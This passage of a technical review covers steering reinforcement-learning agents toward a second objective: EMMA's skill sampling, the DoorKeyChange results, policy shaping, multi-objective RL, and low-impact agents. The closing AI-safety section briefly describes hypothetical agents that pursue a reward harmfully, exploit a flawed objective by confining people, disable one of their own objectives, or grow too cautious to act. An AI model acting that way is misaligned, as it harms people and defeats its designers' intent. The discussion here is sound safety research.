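where p(z) is the probability of choosing that skill. With five equally likely skills, the reward is log 1 − log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 when the classifier is certain of the right skill and 0 when it can only guess. If it gives the right skill a probability of 0.05, the reward is −1.39. Each skill therefore earns more by going where the others don't. DIAYN also encourages each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which pushes the skills further apart.

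DIAYN produced skills for running, hopping and flipping on simulated bodies, and some of them happened to solve a standard benchmark task. Bhagat and colleagues instead add DIAYN's reward to the task reward, hoping for several skills that each complete the task in a distinguishable way.

### The skill-sampling algorithm

Before each episode, EMMA takes these steps:

1. Generate s observations. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, supplies 1,000 of them.
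2. Calculate the interest I_x = f(x) of each observation x.
3. Run DIAYN's classifier on each observation to get q(z|x), the probability that it belongs to skill z.
4. Calculate each skill's average interest, A_z = Σ q(z|x) I_x / Σ q(z|x), where both sums run over the observations.
5. Turn the averages into probabilities with a softmax, P_z = exp(A_z) / Σ exp(A_k), where the sum runs over all skills.
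6. Mix in a uniform distribution over the w skills: p(z) = η/w + (1 − η)P_z.
7. Draw a skill from p(z) and use it for the whole episode.

As an example of step 4, suppose there are only two observations. The first has an interest of 1.0, and the classifier assigns it a probability of 0.9 for a given skill. The second has an interest of 0.2 and a probability of 0.3 for the same skill. The skill's average interest is (0.9 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.8.

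The number η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the program ignores interest, and at η = 0 it uses the softmax alone. Bhagat and colleagues introduced η to help every skill learn the task, but they set η to 0 because the skills learned the task without this help in more than 80% of runs.

This departs from the original DIAYN, in which Eysenbach and colleagues kept all skills equally likely because an earlier method that learned the probabilities soon sampled only a handful of skills and stopped training the rest. EMMA is partly protected against this because interest in a place should fall as the external model learns from it. But a skill with low interest from the start could still go mostly untrained at η = 0.

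### Four routes as four skills

Suppose the agent has learned the four routes as four skills, and step 4 gives them average interests of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0.

| | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of route 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Probability of route 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Probability of route 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of route 4 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Mean task return | 7.28 | 7.40 | 7.51 |
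| Mean discounted interest | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

At η = 0, the agent's return is 0.82 below the best task return, 8.1. Most of this loss, 0.59, would occur even if the agent chose skills at random, because two of the four skills take longer routes. Steering by interest adds the other 0.23. A designer who wants to reduce the loss should therefore look at the skills first.

The algorithm also doesn't account for how well each skill does the task. An agent that took route 4 in 41% of episodes and route 2 in the rest would collect the same 0.53 of interest with a mean task return of 7.47. EMMA's return is lower because it takes route 1, which offers no interest, in 15% of episodes and route 3 in 25%.

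Steering can change the agent's behavior without retraining. If the safety model learns everything it can from route 4's point, that route's average interest drops to 0 and its probability falls from 0.40 to 0.20 in the next episode. If the reward included a bonus instead, the policy would first have to unlearn the detour. But with steering, the agent still takes route 4 in a fifth of episodes, even though it is now the worst choice for both objectives.

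The scale of the interest field acts as a hidden weight. If the same interests were ten times as large, route 4's probability would be 0.99 and the mean task return 6.57. If they were a tenth as large, the four probabilities would all lie between 0.23 and 0.27. The key example's variance of 30 is very large on this scale, because a skill whose average interest is 5 higher than another's is 148 times as likely to be chosen. A designer could control this effect by dividing the averages by an adjustable constant before the softmax, but the published algorithm has no such constant.

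Averaging also dilutes interest on long routes. If the generated observations covered every step evenly and only the point itself were interesting, route 4's average would be 1.0/5 = 0.2 instead of 1.0, and its probability would be only 0.27.

### The key-swap experiment

Bhagat and colleagues tested EMMA in DoorKeyChange, a grid world with a locked red door, a red key and a blue key. The agent has to open the door and reach a goal behind it. For the first 5 million training steps, the red key opens the door. Then, without warning, only the blue key opens it for another 5 million steps.

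The external model predicts the distance to whichever key currently works, or 14 if that key is out of view. After the swap, its old predictions are wrong. Bhagat and colleagues measured how many steps the model took to bring its error below a threshold and the lowest error it reached. They took both measurements on data from the agent's own behaviour and on data from an agent acting at random.

Bhagat and colleagues compared EMMA with PPO, the learning algorithm all the methods use, and with DIAYN without steering. A fourth method included interest in the reward and gave the policy a summary of the current interest field as an extra input. They ran each method 10 times, left out runs that never learned the task, and reported the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the remaining runs.

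They also varied how many training passes the external model made over each batch of data. In the table, PPO's result is 1 in every column, and lower results are better.

| Passes | Method | Steps, own data | Steps, random data | Lowest error, own data | Lowest error, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | EMMA | **0.45** | **0.95** | **0.79** | **0.68** |
| 8 | Interest in the reward | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
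| 8 | DIAYN | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| 4 | EMMA | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.78 | **0.60** |
| 4 | Interest in the reward | **0.63** | **0.86** | **0.75** | 0.69 |
| 4 | DIAYN | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 1 | EMMA | 1.14 | 0.97 | 1.01 | **0.83** |
| 1 | Interest in the reward | 1.03 | **0.95** | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| 1 | DIAYN | 1.08 | 1.01 | **0.95** | 0.90 |

With eight passes, EMMA's external model needed 55% fewer steps than PPO's to reach the threshold on the agent's own data. With DIAYN alone, the reduction was 33%, so more than half of the improvement came from having varied skills. On random data, EMMA's reduction was only 5%.

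The random-data columns give a fairer comparison because in the other two, each method's model is evaluated on data from a different agent, and one agent's data may be easier to predict. For example, an agent that rarely has the working key in view produces many observations for which the answer is always 14.

With four passes, adding interest to the reward beat EMMA on three of the four measures. With one pass, most of the gains over PPO disappeared, and EMMA was 14% slower than PPO on its own data. Bhagat and colleagues explain that a model that has not fully learned from an observation would benefit from seeing it again, so new observations have less of an advantage. This accounts for the results with one pass, but not for the change in ranking between eight passes and four.

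EMMA had the lowest error on random data at all three settings, 17% to 40% lower than PPO's. This is the best evidence that steering helped, because the result persisted when the training schedule changed and every method was tested on data from the same random behaviour.

### What happened to the task

At least 80% of EMMA runs learned the task, compared with at least 70% when interest was part of the reward. EMMA's agents learned the task somewhat less efficiently than PPO's. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this more to DIAYN than to the steering. The worked example is consistent with that explanation, since choosing the skills at random accounted for most of the loss there.

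These results show little about whether the second objective interferes with the task. Leaving out failed runs is reasonable when measuring the external model, because an agent that fails the task can make the model look better than it should. But anyone checking for harm to the task needs to see the runs that failed because of the second objective. The task-reward curves use the interquartile mean of all 10 runs, which drops the lowest quarter, so two complete failures would not affect them.

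Dropping runs also leaves little data. If 8 of 10 runs learn the task, the interquartile mean averages only 4 of them, and the tables don't show how much these runs vary. The differences of 5% to 10% could easily be due to chance.

DoorKeyChange is also an easy case because the external model needs observations of the same working key that the agent must find to complete the task. A single grid world where the two objectives overlap this much can't show how EMMA would handle a real conflict, such as the mining robot's.

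Bhagat and colleagues also tried using the policy itself as the external model, which makes interest an ordinary exploration signal. In that setup, EMMA earned about the same task reward as PPO and DIAYN.

### Are the rewards unchanged?

EMMA keeps interest out of the reward, but it adds the DIAYN reward to R, which, like any other bonus, can change the best policy.

Suppose the classifier recognises every skill with certainty at every step. Each step then earns an extra d = β log w, where β is the weight on DIAYN's reward and w is the number of skills. An N-step route in the example is worth

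10 × 0.9ᴺ⁻¹ + d(1 − 0.9ᴺ)/0.1.

If d is above 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, this total rises with N, so the agent gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. With four skills, log 4 ≈ 1.39, so any weight above 0.80 is enough to cause this. Bhagat and colleagues list a β of 5 for DIAYN, which is presumably this weight. Their agents still finished the task in most runs, perhaps because a real classifier often cannot tell the skills apart, which makes the extra reward much smaller.

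The problem comes from the term −log p(z). Bhagat and colleagues treat it as normalisation because it is the same for every skill. But when the agent controls how long an episode lasts, a constant positive reward per step encourages it to prolong the episode. Without this term, DIAYN's reward is log q(z|s), which is never positive, so the agent would have an incentive to end the episode sooner.

Removing DIAYN's reward would leave the learner with only R, but it would also remove the incentive for skills to differ. An agent that trained every skill on R alone and learned well would have only routes 1 and 2 available, and might learn route 1 under every skill label. Learning routes 3 and 4 requires a training signal other than R. Some methods encourage skills to differ while requiring each one to keep a minimum task return, but EMMA has no such requirement.

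### When the useful skill does not exist

EMMA can choose only among the skills the agent has learned, and DIAYN's reward does not depend on interest. If all the skills pass the same side of a tunnel, EMMA cannot get a reading from the other side, whichever label it chooses.

Viteri and colleagues give a small example in which one action reveals an unknown fact about the environment. Even the best set of DIAYN skills takes this action at most half the time. This is because DIAYN rewards skills for differing from each other, and learning the fact does not make them differ more.

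Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, also found practical problems when they tested DIAYN on grid worlds, including DoorKey, the kind of task from which DoorKeyChange derives. Adding DIAYN's reward to the task reward worked badly, so they trained the skills first and the task afterwards, but the agents still did worse than plain PPO. On an 8 × 8 DoorKey with image observations, PPO first found the reward after about 31,000 frames on average, while none of the five DIAYN agents found it in 15 million frames of task training. Their skills tended to take them to corners and other easily recognised places.

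In more than 80% of EMMA's runs, the agent learned a similar task with the two rewards added together, so combining them can work. But before relying on the skills, a designer should check what they do by running each one several times and recording the task return and the places the agent visits.

*AMPED* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It trains skills on both an exploration reward and a diversity reward, and adjusts the two learning signals when they conflict. When the agent then learns a task, it uses a skill selector instead of choosing skills at random.

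### Does disagreement notice that the world has changed?

EMMA is meant for changing environments, but disagreement between dropout runs may be low just after a change. When the keys swap, the external model still predicts the distance to the red key. The dropout runs may all agree on this prediction, because the observations look the same as before even though the correct predictions have changed.

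In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) measured this effect in a simulated robot that pushes a block. Three models predicted what the robot's camera would show next, and their disagreement served as the uncertainty estimate. In familiar conditions, disagreement predicted errors fairly well (rank correlation 0.56). When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the block's movement, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal level.

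The three models stayed fixed during these tests, whereas EMMA's external model keeps learning. After the swap, the agent has to try the blue key to complete its task, and training on the new answers can then raise disagreement where they conflict with the old ones. The mining robot might have no such reason to visit a tunnel whose temperature has changed. Khan and Šiljak found that the error between prediction and observation did rise on the slippery floor, to 2.08 times its normal level. A designer could use this error to detect changes and disagreement to decide where the robot goes next, since only disagreement can be computed for places it hasn't visited.

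Other recent work is divided on whether such signals are good enough to direct data collection:

- *World Action Verifier* (2026) chose training examples by how much a video model and a world model disagreed about what would happen next. The world model started with 200 examples and gained 100 in each of three rounds. This selection and an oracle gave the lowest prediction errors of the strategies compared.
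- *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that steering a robot by its world model's uncertainty was hard to make reliable. The signal drifted as the model learned, which complicated monitoring and safety, so the researchers encouraged varied behaviour instead.
- *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) is closest to EMMA. It uses skills to gather informative data for a world model, and ensemble disagreement to find the environment where that model is weakest. Unlike EMMA, it also trains the exploration policy on the information objective.

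### Policy shaping

Policy shaping changes the probabilities of individual actions, so it needs no skills. In the version that Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, a second policy represents a person's advice, and the agent multiplies the two policies' probabilities. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) gives the formula as

Pr(a) = Pr_q(a) Pr_c(a) / Σ Pr_q(a′) Pr_c(a′),

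where Pr_q comes from the agent's own experience, Pr_c comes from the advice, and the sum runs over all actions. DEEP combines its task policy and explorer in the same way while gathering data.

A designer can also average the two policies. In the table, the task policy strongly prefers the short routes, and the interest policy uses EMMA's probabilities at η = 0. Choosing a route counts as one action.

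| | Task policy | Interest policy | Product | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Route 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.325 |
| Route 3 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Route 4 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.215 |
| Mean task return | 8.00 | 7.28 | 7.93 | 7.64 |
| Mean discounted interest | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The product favours route 2, which has a reasonable probability under both policies, and loses little task return. With the average, the interest policy can send the agent along route 4 even when the task policy gives that route a very low probability.

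Bhagat and colleagues did not assume that anyone could supply the second policy, so they did not use policy shaping. Each action's score must account for later steps, because the agent in the example chooses its route on step 1 but reaches the point of interest on step 2. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate value function to provide such scores, with fairness as the second objective. It adds a multiple of these scores to the trained policy's scores and applies a softmax. The method works with policies trained by DQN, A2C and PPO. It also rescales the fairness scores to a standard size across actions, which avoids EMMA's scale problem but can make a trivial difference look important.

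If the designer applies policy shaping only after training, the learner really does receive exactly R. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, show how little this protects the task. They trained agents to score points in text-based games and then steered them away from harmful actions, such as killing or deception, using

π(a) = (1 − α)P_RL(a) + αP_attribute(a),

where P_RL is the trained policy and P_attribute prefers actions that a classifier considers less harmful. Across ten games, the average score was 29.67 points without steering, 15.6 at α = 0.5 and 11.9 at α = 1. An agent that acted at random scored 11.98.

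Steering reduced harm: with the random agent's ethical violations set to 100, the unsteered agent's total was 162, and the steered agents averaged 100 at α = 0.5. But an agent trained with a penalty for harmful actions reached 106 and still scored 27.65 points. The totals are not perfectly comparable, because each steered agent tried to avoid only one kind of harm. Even so, changing the training preserved far more of the task score here than steering a finished policy did. An agent that trains with the penalty can look for other ways to score, while a steered agent's policy was trained without accounting for the actions that steering would push it to take.

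*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that Griffith and colleagues' method outperformed reward shaping, but that they tested it with a simulated adviser instead of real people. This makes the result weaker evidence about human advice.

### Goal-conditioned policies

A goal-conditioned policy takes a target state as its extra input, so the designer can send the agent to a particular place. With EMMA, the designer can do this only if one of the skills happens to pass that place.

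*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits each episode into two phases: the agent first travels to a chosen state at the edge of the region it knows, then continues to the main goal. A designer could serve a second objective in the same way by making a point of interest the first target. Sending the mining robot to route 4's point and then to the goal would give a task return of 6.561, and the designer could decide before each trip whether the reading was worth the lost return.

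The agent needs separate training to reach the targets. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) selects practice targets on which several value functions disagree, since these are likely to be neither too easy nor too hard. Like EMMA, it uses disagreement to choose what the agent attempts and does not change the learning algorithm. But its value functions estimate the agent's prospects of success, so practicing where they disagree improves the agent's abilities rather than an external model.

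The designer can also stop the detours without retraining the agent. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent collects data by heading for states it has visited before. Every 25 steps, a program samples 32 candidates from a pool of 512 recent states and picks the one that best matches the final goal in a learned representation. At deployment, the designer drops the program and gives the agent the final goal directly.

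Goal conditioning also changes the reward used in training. To reach any requested place, a policy has to learn from success at reaching many places, but in the four-route example R rewards reaching only one. The mining robot would therefore need an additional training signal for reaching points of interest, just as EMMA needs one to make its skills different.

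## How multi-objective reinforcement learning handles a second objective

The methods described so far either add the second objective to the task reward or keep it out of the reward altogether. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead gives the second objective its own reward, separate from the task reward. Its basic model, the multi-objective Markov decision process, has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but the agent receives a vector of rewards after each step, with one entry per objective.

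In the four-route example, the vector is (task reward, interest). An agent on route 4 receives (0, 1) on step 2, (10, 0) on step 5 and (0, 0) on the other steps. A policy's value is the expected discounted sum of these vectors,

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

so the value of route 4 is (6.561, 0.9).

### Which routes are worth considering

Two vectors, unlike two single numbers, cannot always be ranked, because each may be higher in one entry. Policy A Pareto-dominates policy B if A is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Route 2, at (8.1, 0.27), dominates route 1, at (8.1, 0). Neither route 2 nor route 3, at (7.29, 0.45), dominates the other, because route 2 has the higher task return and route 3 has more interest. Route 4 has the lowest task return but the most interest, so no other route dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy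 dominates. If the agent has to take the same route on every trip, the front consists of routes 2, 3 and 4.

Someone still has to choose among the policies on the Pareto front. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) represents this choice with a utility function, which turns a policy's value vector into one number that measures how much the user wants that policy. If more of either objective never lowers the utility, some policy on the front always has the highest utility, so the user can ignore route 1, which is not on the front.

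The weighted sum, task return + β × interest, is the simplest utility function. The policies that maximise a weighted sum for at least one set of positive weights form the convex hull. In the example, these are routes 2 and 4.

To see why the hull excludes route 3, suppose the agent takes route 4 with probability 10/19 and route 2 otherwise. Its average task return is 7.29, the same as route 3's, and its average interest is 0.60, compared with 0.45 for route 3. This mixture therefore has a higher weighted sum than route 3 at every positive β. Since the mixture's sum is an average of the sums for routes 2 and 4, at least one of those routes must also have a higher sum than route 3.

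Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case with two minerals. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has some of both. An owner with two kinds of client may prefer the third site, but if it holds too little of each mineral, no pair of prices per kilo will make it the most valuable site.

If the user accepts mixtures, route 3 is no longer on the Pareto front, because the mixture dominates it. Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of policies from the hull can match or beat every other policy on average. A full Pareto front is necessary only if the user wants several policies to choose from, may have a non-linear utility function and does not accept mixtures.

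Random choices are sometimes unacceptable, for example when the policy selects a patient's treatment. The mining robot could avoid them by alternating between routes 2 and 4, which gives averages of 7.33 and 0.585, better than route 3 on both objectives. It would only need to remember which route it took last.

### A good average or a good result every time

No single trip under the mixture looks like its average. Each one yields either (8.1, 0.27) or (6.561, 0.9). Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguish two criteria that treat this differently:

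- Scalarised expected returns, u(E[return]), is the utility of the average return.
- Expected scalarised returns, E[u(return)], is the average utility of the individual runs.

For example, if a commuter has flexible working hours, an early arrival can make up for a late one, so only the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter needs a good journey each day.

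The two criteria agree when the utility function is a weighted sum, but not for most other utility functions. Suppose the utility is (task return − 6) × interest, which is low if either factor is low.

| Policy | Utility of the average return | Average utility of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Route 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Route 3 | 0.58 | **0.58** |
| Route 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mixture of 2 and 4 | **0.78** | 0.53 |

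Under the second criterion, the mixture is only as good as the average of its two routes, so route 3 is best. The right policy to deploy may therefore be one that no weighted sum can select. The first criterion suits the safety model, because that model pools readings from many trips, while the second would suit a mine whose customers need a reasonable load from every trip.

### Learning one policy

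If the utility function is known before training, the algorithm needs to find only one policy. The simplest approach extends a method such as Q-learning by storing a vector of Q-values for each action, one for each objective, and applying the utility function to these vectors to choose an action. If the utility function is a weighted sum, this is equivalent to training on the weighted sum of the rewards, and the usual convergence proofs apply. Roijers and colleagues note that the separate values may still be easier to learn, because the algorithm can estimate each one without the parts of the state that are irrelevant to its objective.

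Q-learning assumes that the best way to continue from a state does not depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. Non-linear utility functions break this assumption. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the utility is the smaller of the two returns, and the agent can finish with either (4, 4) or (0, 5):

- If it has already collected (3, 3), the totals are (7, 7) and (3, 8), with utilities of 7 and 3, so it should choose (4, 4).
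- If it has already collected (5, 0), the totals are (9, 4) and (5, 5), with utilities of 4 and 5, so it should choose (0, 5).

Some algorithms apply Q-learning anyway, and may converge to a poor policy or fail to converge. Others include the rewards collected so far in the state, which can restore convergence but makes learning slow because there are many more states. A third approach learns policies for several weighted sums of the objectives and switches between them to steer the average return towards a target.

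Policy-search methods adjust the policy directly, so they can work with any utility function. Hayes and colleagues describe one that applies the utility function to the complete return of each episode and therefore optimises the average utility of individual runs.

### Learning a set of policies

Often the utility function is not known during training. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a transport network that must balance journey times against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning every day may take too long, so the operator can prepare a set of policies in advance and use the best one for that day's price. In other cases, nobody can write the function down, as when a new train line would spoil a view. People can then choose from a list of real alternatives, which is usually easier than putting weights on hypothetical ones.

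An outer-loop algorithm finds such a set by running a single-policy algorithm repeatedly with different weights. This can waste runs, as in the four-route example, where weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 all lead to route 2. Reusing what the agent learned for similar weights and choosing the weights more carefully both save some computation. One method, optimistic linear support, tries the weight at which the policies found so far tie. Once it has found routes 2 and 4, it tries β ≈ 2.44, and if no policy does better there, no other weight will lead to a new one. This assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weight. Even then, the search cannot find route 3.

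An inner-loop algorithm learns the whole set at once. Pareto Q-learning stores several vectors for each action and deletes the dominated ones. It can find route 3, but the sets can grow very large. When Hayes and colleagues wrote their guide, these methods mostly required problems with few enough states to store in a table.

With neural networks, a common solution is to give the network the objectives' weights as an extra input, so it can behave differently for each set of weights. The Never Give Up agent has a similar design.

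Learning several policies generally takes more experience than learning one. Off-policy learning reduces the extra experience needed because the algorithm can use the same data for every policy. A learned model of the environment reduces it further, since finding another policy then takes only computation.

Comparing two sets of policies is also difficult. Researchers often use the hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area a set dominates, measured from a reference point. Adding route 3 to routes 2 and 4 increases this area by 2% if the reference point is (0, 0) and by 14% if it is (6, 0), although route 3 is equally useful in both cases. Hayes and colleagues consider the ε-metric more useful. This metric is the smallest ε such that, for every policy on the front, the set contains a policy at most ε worse on each objective. Without route 3, ε is 0.18, because route 2 has a higher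 task return than route 3 and 0.18 less interest.

Research on both kinds of method continues. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) is a comparative study of scalarised methods in discrete environments. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents foundational research on multi-objective methods that is not tied to a specific application.

### Comparison with the other approaches

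The table compares multi-objective methods with three approaches from earlier sections.

| Approach | Who sets the trade-off, and when | Does the task have priority? | Is there a value function for interest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted bonus | The engineer, before training | No | Yes, as part of the total | One policy |
| Multi-objective, known utility | The user, before training | Only if the utility function gives it priority | Usually | One policy |
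| Multi-objective, unknown utility | The user, after training | Only if the user gives it priority | Usually | A set of policies |
| Separate exploration policy | The engineer, before training | Yes, in the deployed policy | Yes, for the explorer | A task policy and an explorer |
| Skill choice in EMMA | The sampling program, before each episode | No | No | One policy with several skills |

Hayes and colleagues object to hand-tuned weights partly because the engineer makes a decision that should belong to the users. An engineer who picks β has to guess both what the users want and how the agent will respond, which is hard to predict because a slightly higher β can abruptly switch the agent to a different route. With a set of policies to choose from, the mine's managers could see that route 4 yields 0.63 more interest than route 2 but 1.539 less task return, and decide for themselves.

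Some evidence suggests that looking at several trade-offs also leads to better policies. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, a device that has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found some better policies.

The Pareto front, however, gives the task no special status. It includes route 4 as well as route 2, even if the agent's final score depends only on R. A designer who wants the task to come first has to build that priority into the utility function or use a method with a built-in order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms of this kind, which maximise the second reward only among policies that are best for the first.

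A user with a set of policies can switch between them as quickly as EMMA switches skills. Switching is enough when the user's preferences change, but the stored values become wrong when the interest of a place changes.

### Is improving a model a reinforcement-learning task?

Bhagat and colleagues argue that existing multi-objective methods do not fit their problem because improving an external model "is not an RL task". Taken literally, this is wrong, since one of the methods they tested used an interest signal as a reward.

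Their better argument is that interest changes as the external model learns, so a value function for interest would lag behind. Suppose each visit to route 4's point halves its interest, and a critic moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the critic starts with the correct value of 0.9, its estimate after five visits is still 0.66, but the next visit is worth only 0.03. EMMA avoids this delay by recalculating interest before each episode.

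In a multi-objective decision process, the reward for a step depends only on the states and the action involved. But the worth of a temperature reading also depends on what the safety model has already learned, which the state does not include. Adding the model's parameters to the state would solve this in principle, but would make the state far too large for most algorithms. Novelty bonuses have the same problem, and agents such as Agent57 still learn usable value functions for them, so a reward that changes as the model learns does not rule out reinforcement learning.

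A multi-objective method can also avoid much of the delay by treating each place as a separate objective. The reward for visiting a place is then always 1, and the place's current interest becomes the weight on that objective. Route 4 has the value (6.561, 0, 0, 0.9), where the last three entries are discounted visits to the places on routes 2, 3 and 4. If the interest of the place on route 4 falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the route's total interest immediately falls from 0.9 to 0.09, without new learning. Hayes and colleagues classify a closely related technique, successor features, as a special case of multi-objective learning with linear weights.

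This works for a mine with a dozen known measuring points. It is much harder if the robot has to judge how interesting a place is from camera images, because then there is no short list of places to use as objectives. This difficulty gives Bhagat and colleagues a practical reason to avoid a value function for interest, but it does not show that multi-objective methods cannot represent their problem.

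### Is one reward enough?

Some researchers doubt that vector rewards are necessary. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Sutton responded to a 2015 talk on the subject by saying "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) claim instead that maximising one reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger still needs to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. Their main evidence from AI is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and strategy in Go from a reward for winning. They accept that an agent may have several objectives, but write that one reward can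 represent weighted combinations of them.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations miss some of the best compromises. Route 3 is one of these, but a designer can still make it the best-scoring route. If the designer triples the interest of route 3's point to 1.5 and sets β to 1, route 3 is worth 7.29 + 1.35 = 8.64, more than any other route. Silver and colleagues similarly argue that a designer can always choose a reward to induce a particular behaviour. But the designer has to know beforehand that route 3 is the right compromise.

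A single reward cannot make the mixture of routes 2 and 4 better than every other policy. Roijers and colleagues cite a theorem that an ordinary discounted problem always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. A reward can make the two routes tie, as the weighted sum does at β ≈ 2.44, but then every mixture of them is equally good, and so is always taking route 4.

Vamplew and colleagues also point to lexicographic preferences, under which any gain on the first objective outweighs any gain on the second, however large. A single number cannot represent such a preference over a continuous range of returns, but it can when there are only four routes, because any positive β below 2.44 makes route 2 the best, as the lexicographic preference does.

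The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues prefer a general solution over methods for special cases such as multiple objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. They argue that an agent built for vector rewards can therefore handle a single reward, but an agent built for a single reward can't handle vector rewards in general.

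A reader of *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, questioned whether applying a utility function to the agent's vector differs from single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. The reader still saw advantages in keeping the vector, because people can inspect it and can change the utility function while the agent is running.

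Hayes and colleagues illustrate the first advantage with a robot that breaks a vase. A single value function might show only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. Separate values could show that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave it too much weight.

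Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain, and the importance of each depends on the animal's condition. This is weaker evidence against Silver and colleagues, because evolution produced these drives while selecting only for reproduction. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on one reward might likewise develop several internal ones, but they think building them in is more practical.

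Much of the dispute therefore arises because the two sides address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what abilities a single reward could produce, while Vamplew and colleagues are more concerned with how people should specify what they want. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes using utility functions to unify single-objective and multi-objective learning.

### The case for multiple objectives in AI safety

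Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward for each round pebble it collects and eventually learns to use tools, persuade people and build a company to get more pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues warn that nothing in this reward discourages the agent from causing harm along the way. They recommend a cycle in which the agent learns a set of policies, a person selects one, and people review the results. If the trade-off was wrong, they can select another policy without retraining the agent.

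The review may also show that an objective is missing, and adding one does require new training. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic system that keeps a city's total pollution low but concentrates it around a school. The designers would then have to add pollution near schools as a separate objective.

The most direct application of multi-objective reinforcement learning to a second objective is in low-impact agents, which pursue a main task while avoiding unnecessary changes to their surroundings, such as knocking over objects. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) gives agents a separate, potential-based reward for low impact. If the potential is lower when the environment is more disturbed, the agent is penalized for causing a disturbance and recovers the loss, apart from discounting,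 by undoing it.

A bonus that must not affect the best policy needs a final potential of zero, but an impact penalty needs a nonzero one because the designer wants to prevent damage that remains at the end of the episode.

The researchers compared these agents with ordinary Q-learning in several test environments. The agents' reward left out part of what the designer wanted, and a separate performance function measured the desired behaviour. The low-impact agents chose actions using several rules based on lexicographic ordering, some with thresholds. With such rules, the agents could find policies that balanced the task and the impact, but during training, an agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of crossing its safety threshold seemed too high.

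The experiments also revealed a problem with noisy value estimates. The four-route example shows how this can arise. Routes 1 and 2 tie on the task, so an agent that puts the task first and uses interest to break ties should take route 2. But if errors of 0.01 make its estimates 8.11 for route 1 and 8.09 for route 2, the tie disappears and the agent takes route 1, ignoring the second objective. An agent using a weighted sum with β = 1 would still take route 2, by 8.36 to 8.11.

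Smith and colleagues replaced the strict threshold with a smooth function that magnifies losses and gives diminishing returns for gains. One version turns a value x into ln(x + 1) if it is positive and 1 − e⁻ˣ if it is negative, so a gain of 3 becomes 1.4 and a loss of 3 becomes −19. On a small test problem about carrying breakable bottles, an agent with a smooth function learned faster than one with a threshold.

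They also hope that multiple objectives will make an agent less likely to exploit flaws in any one of them. An agent that pursues both human happiness and human autonomy, for example, would have a reason not to make people happy by confining them. This is plausible, but the experiments on small test problems provide little evidence about whether it would hold for a much more capable agent.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. More objectives can combine in more ways, which may make the agent's behaviour harder to predict. An agent whose objectives conflict might gain by disabling one of them, and a very cautious agent with many objectives might never act. Designers still have to put the objectives on comparable scales. In the four-route example, applying the smooth function to both returns and adding the results gives 2.66 for route 4 and 2.45 for route 2. If the interest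 signal were a tenth as large, the totals would be 2.11 for route 4 and 2.23 for route 2, so the agent would prefer route 2.

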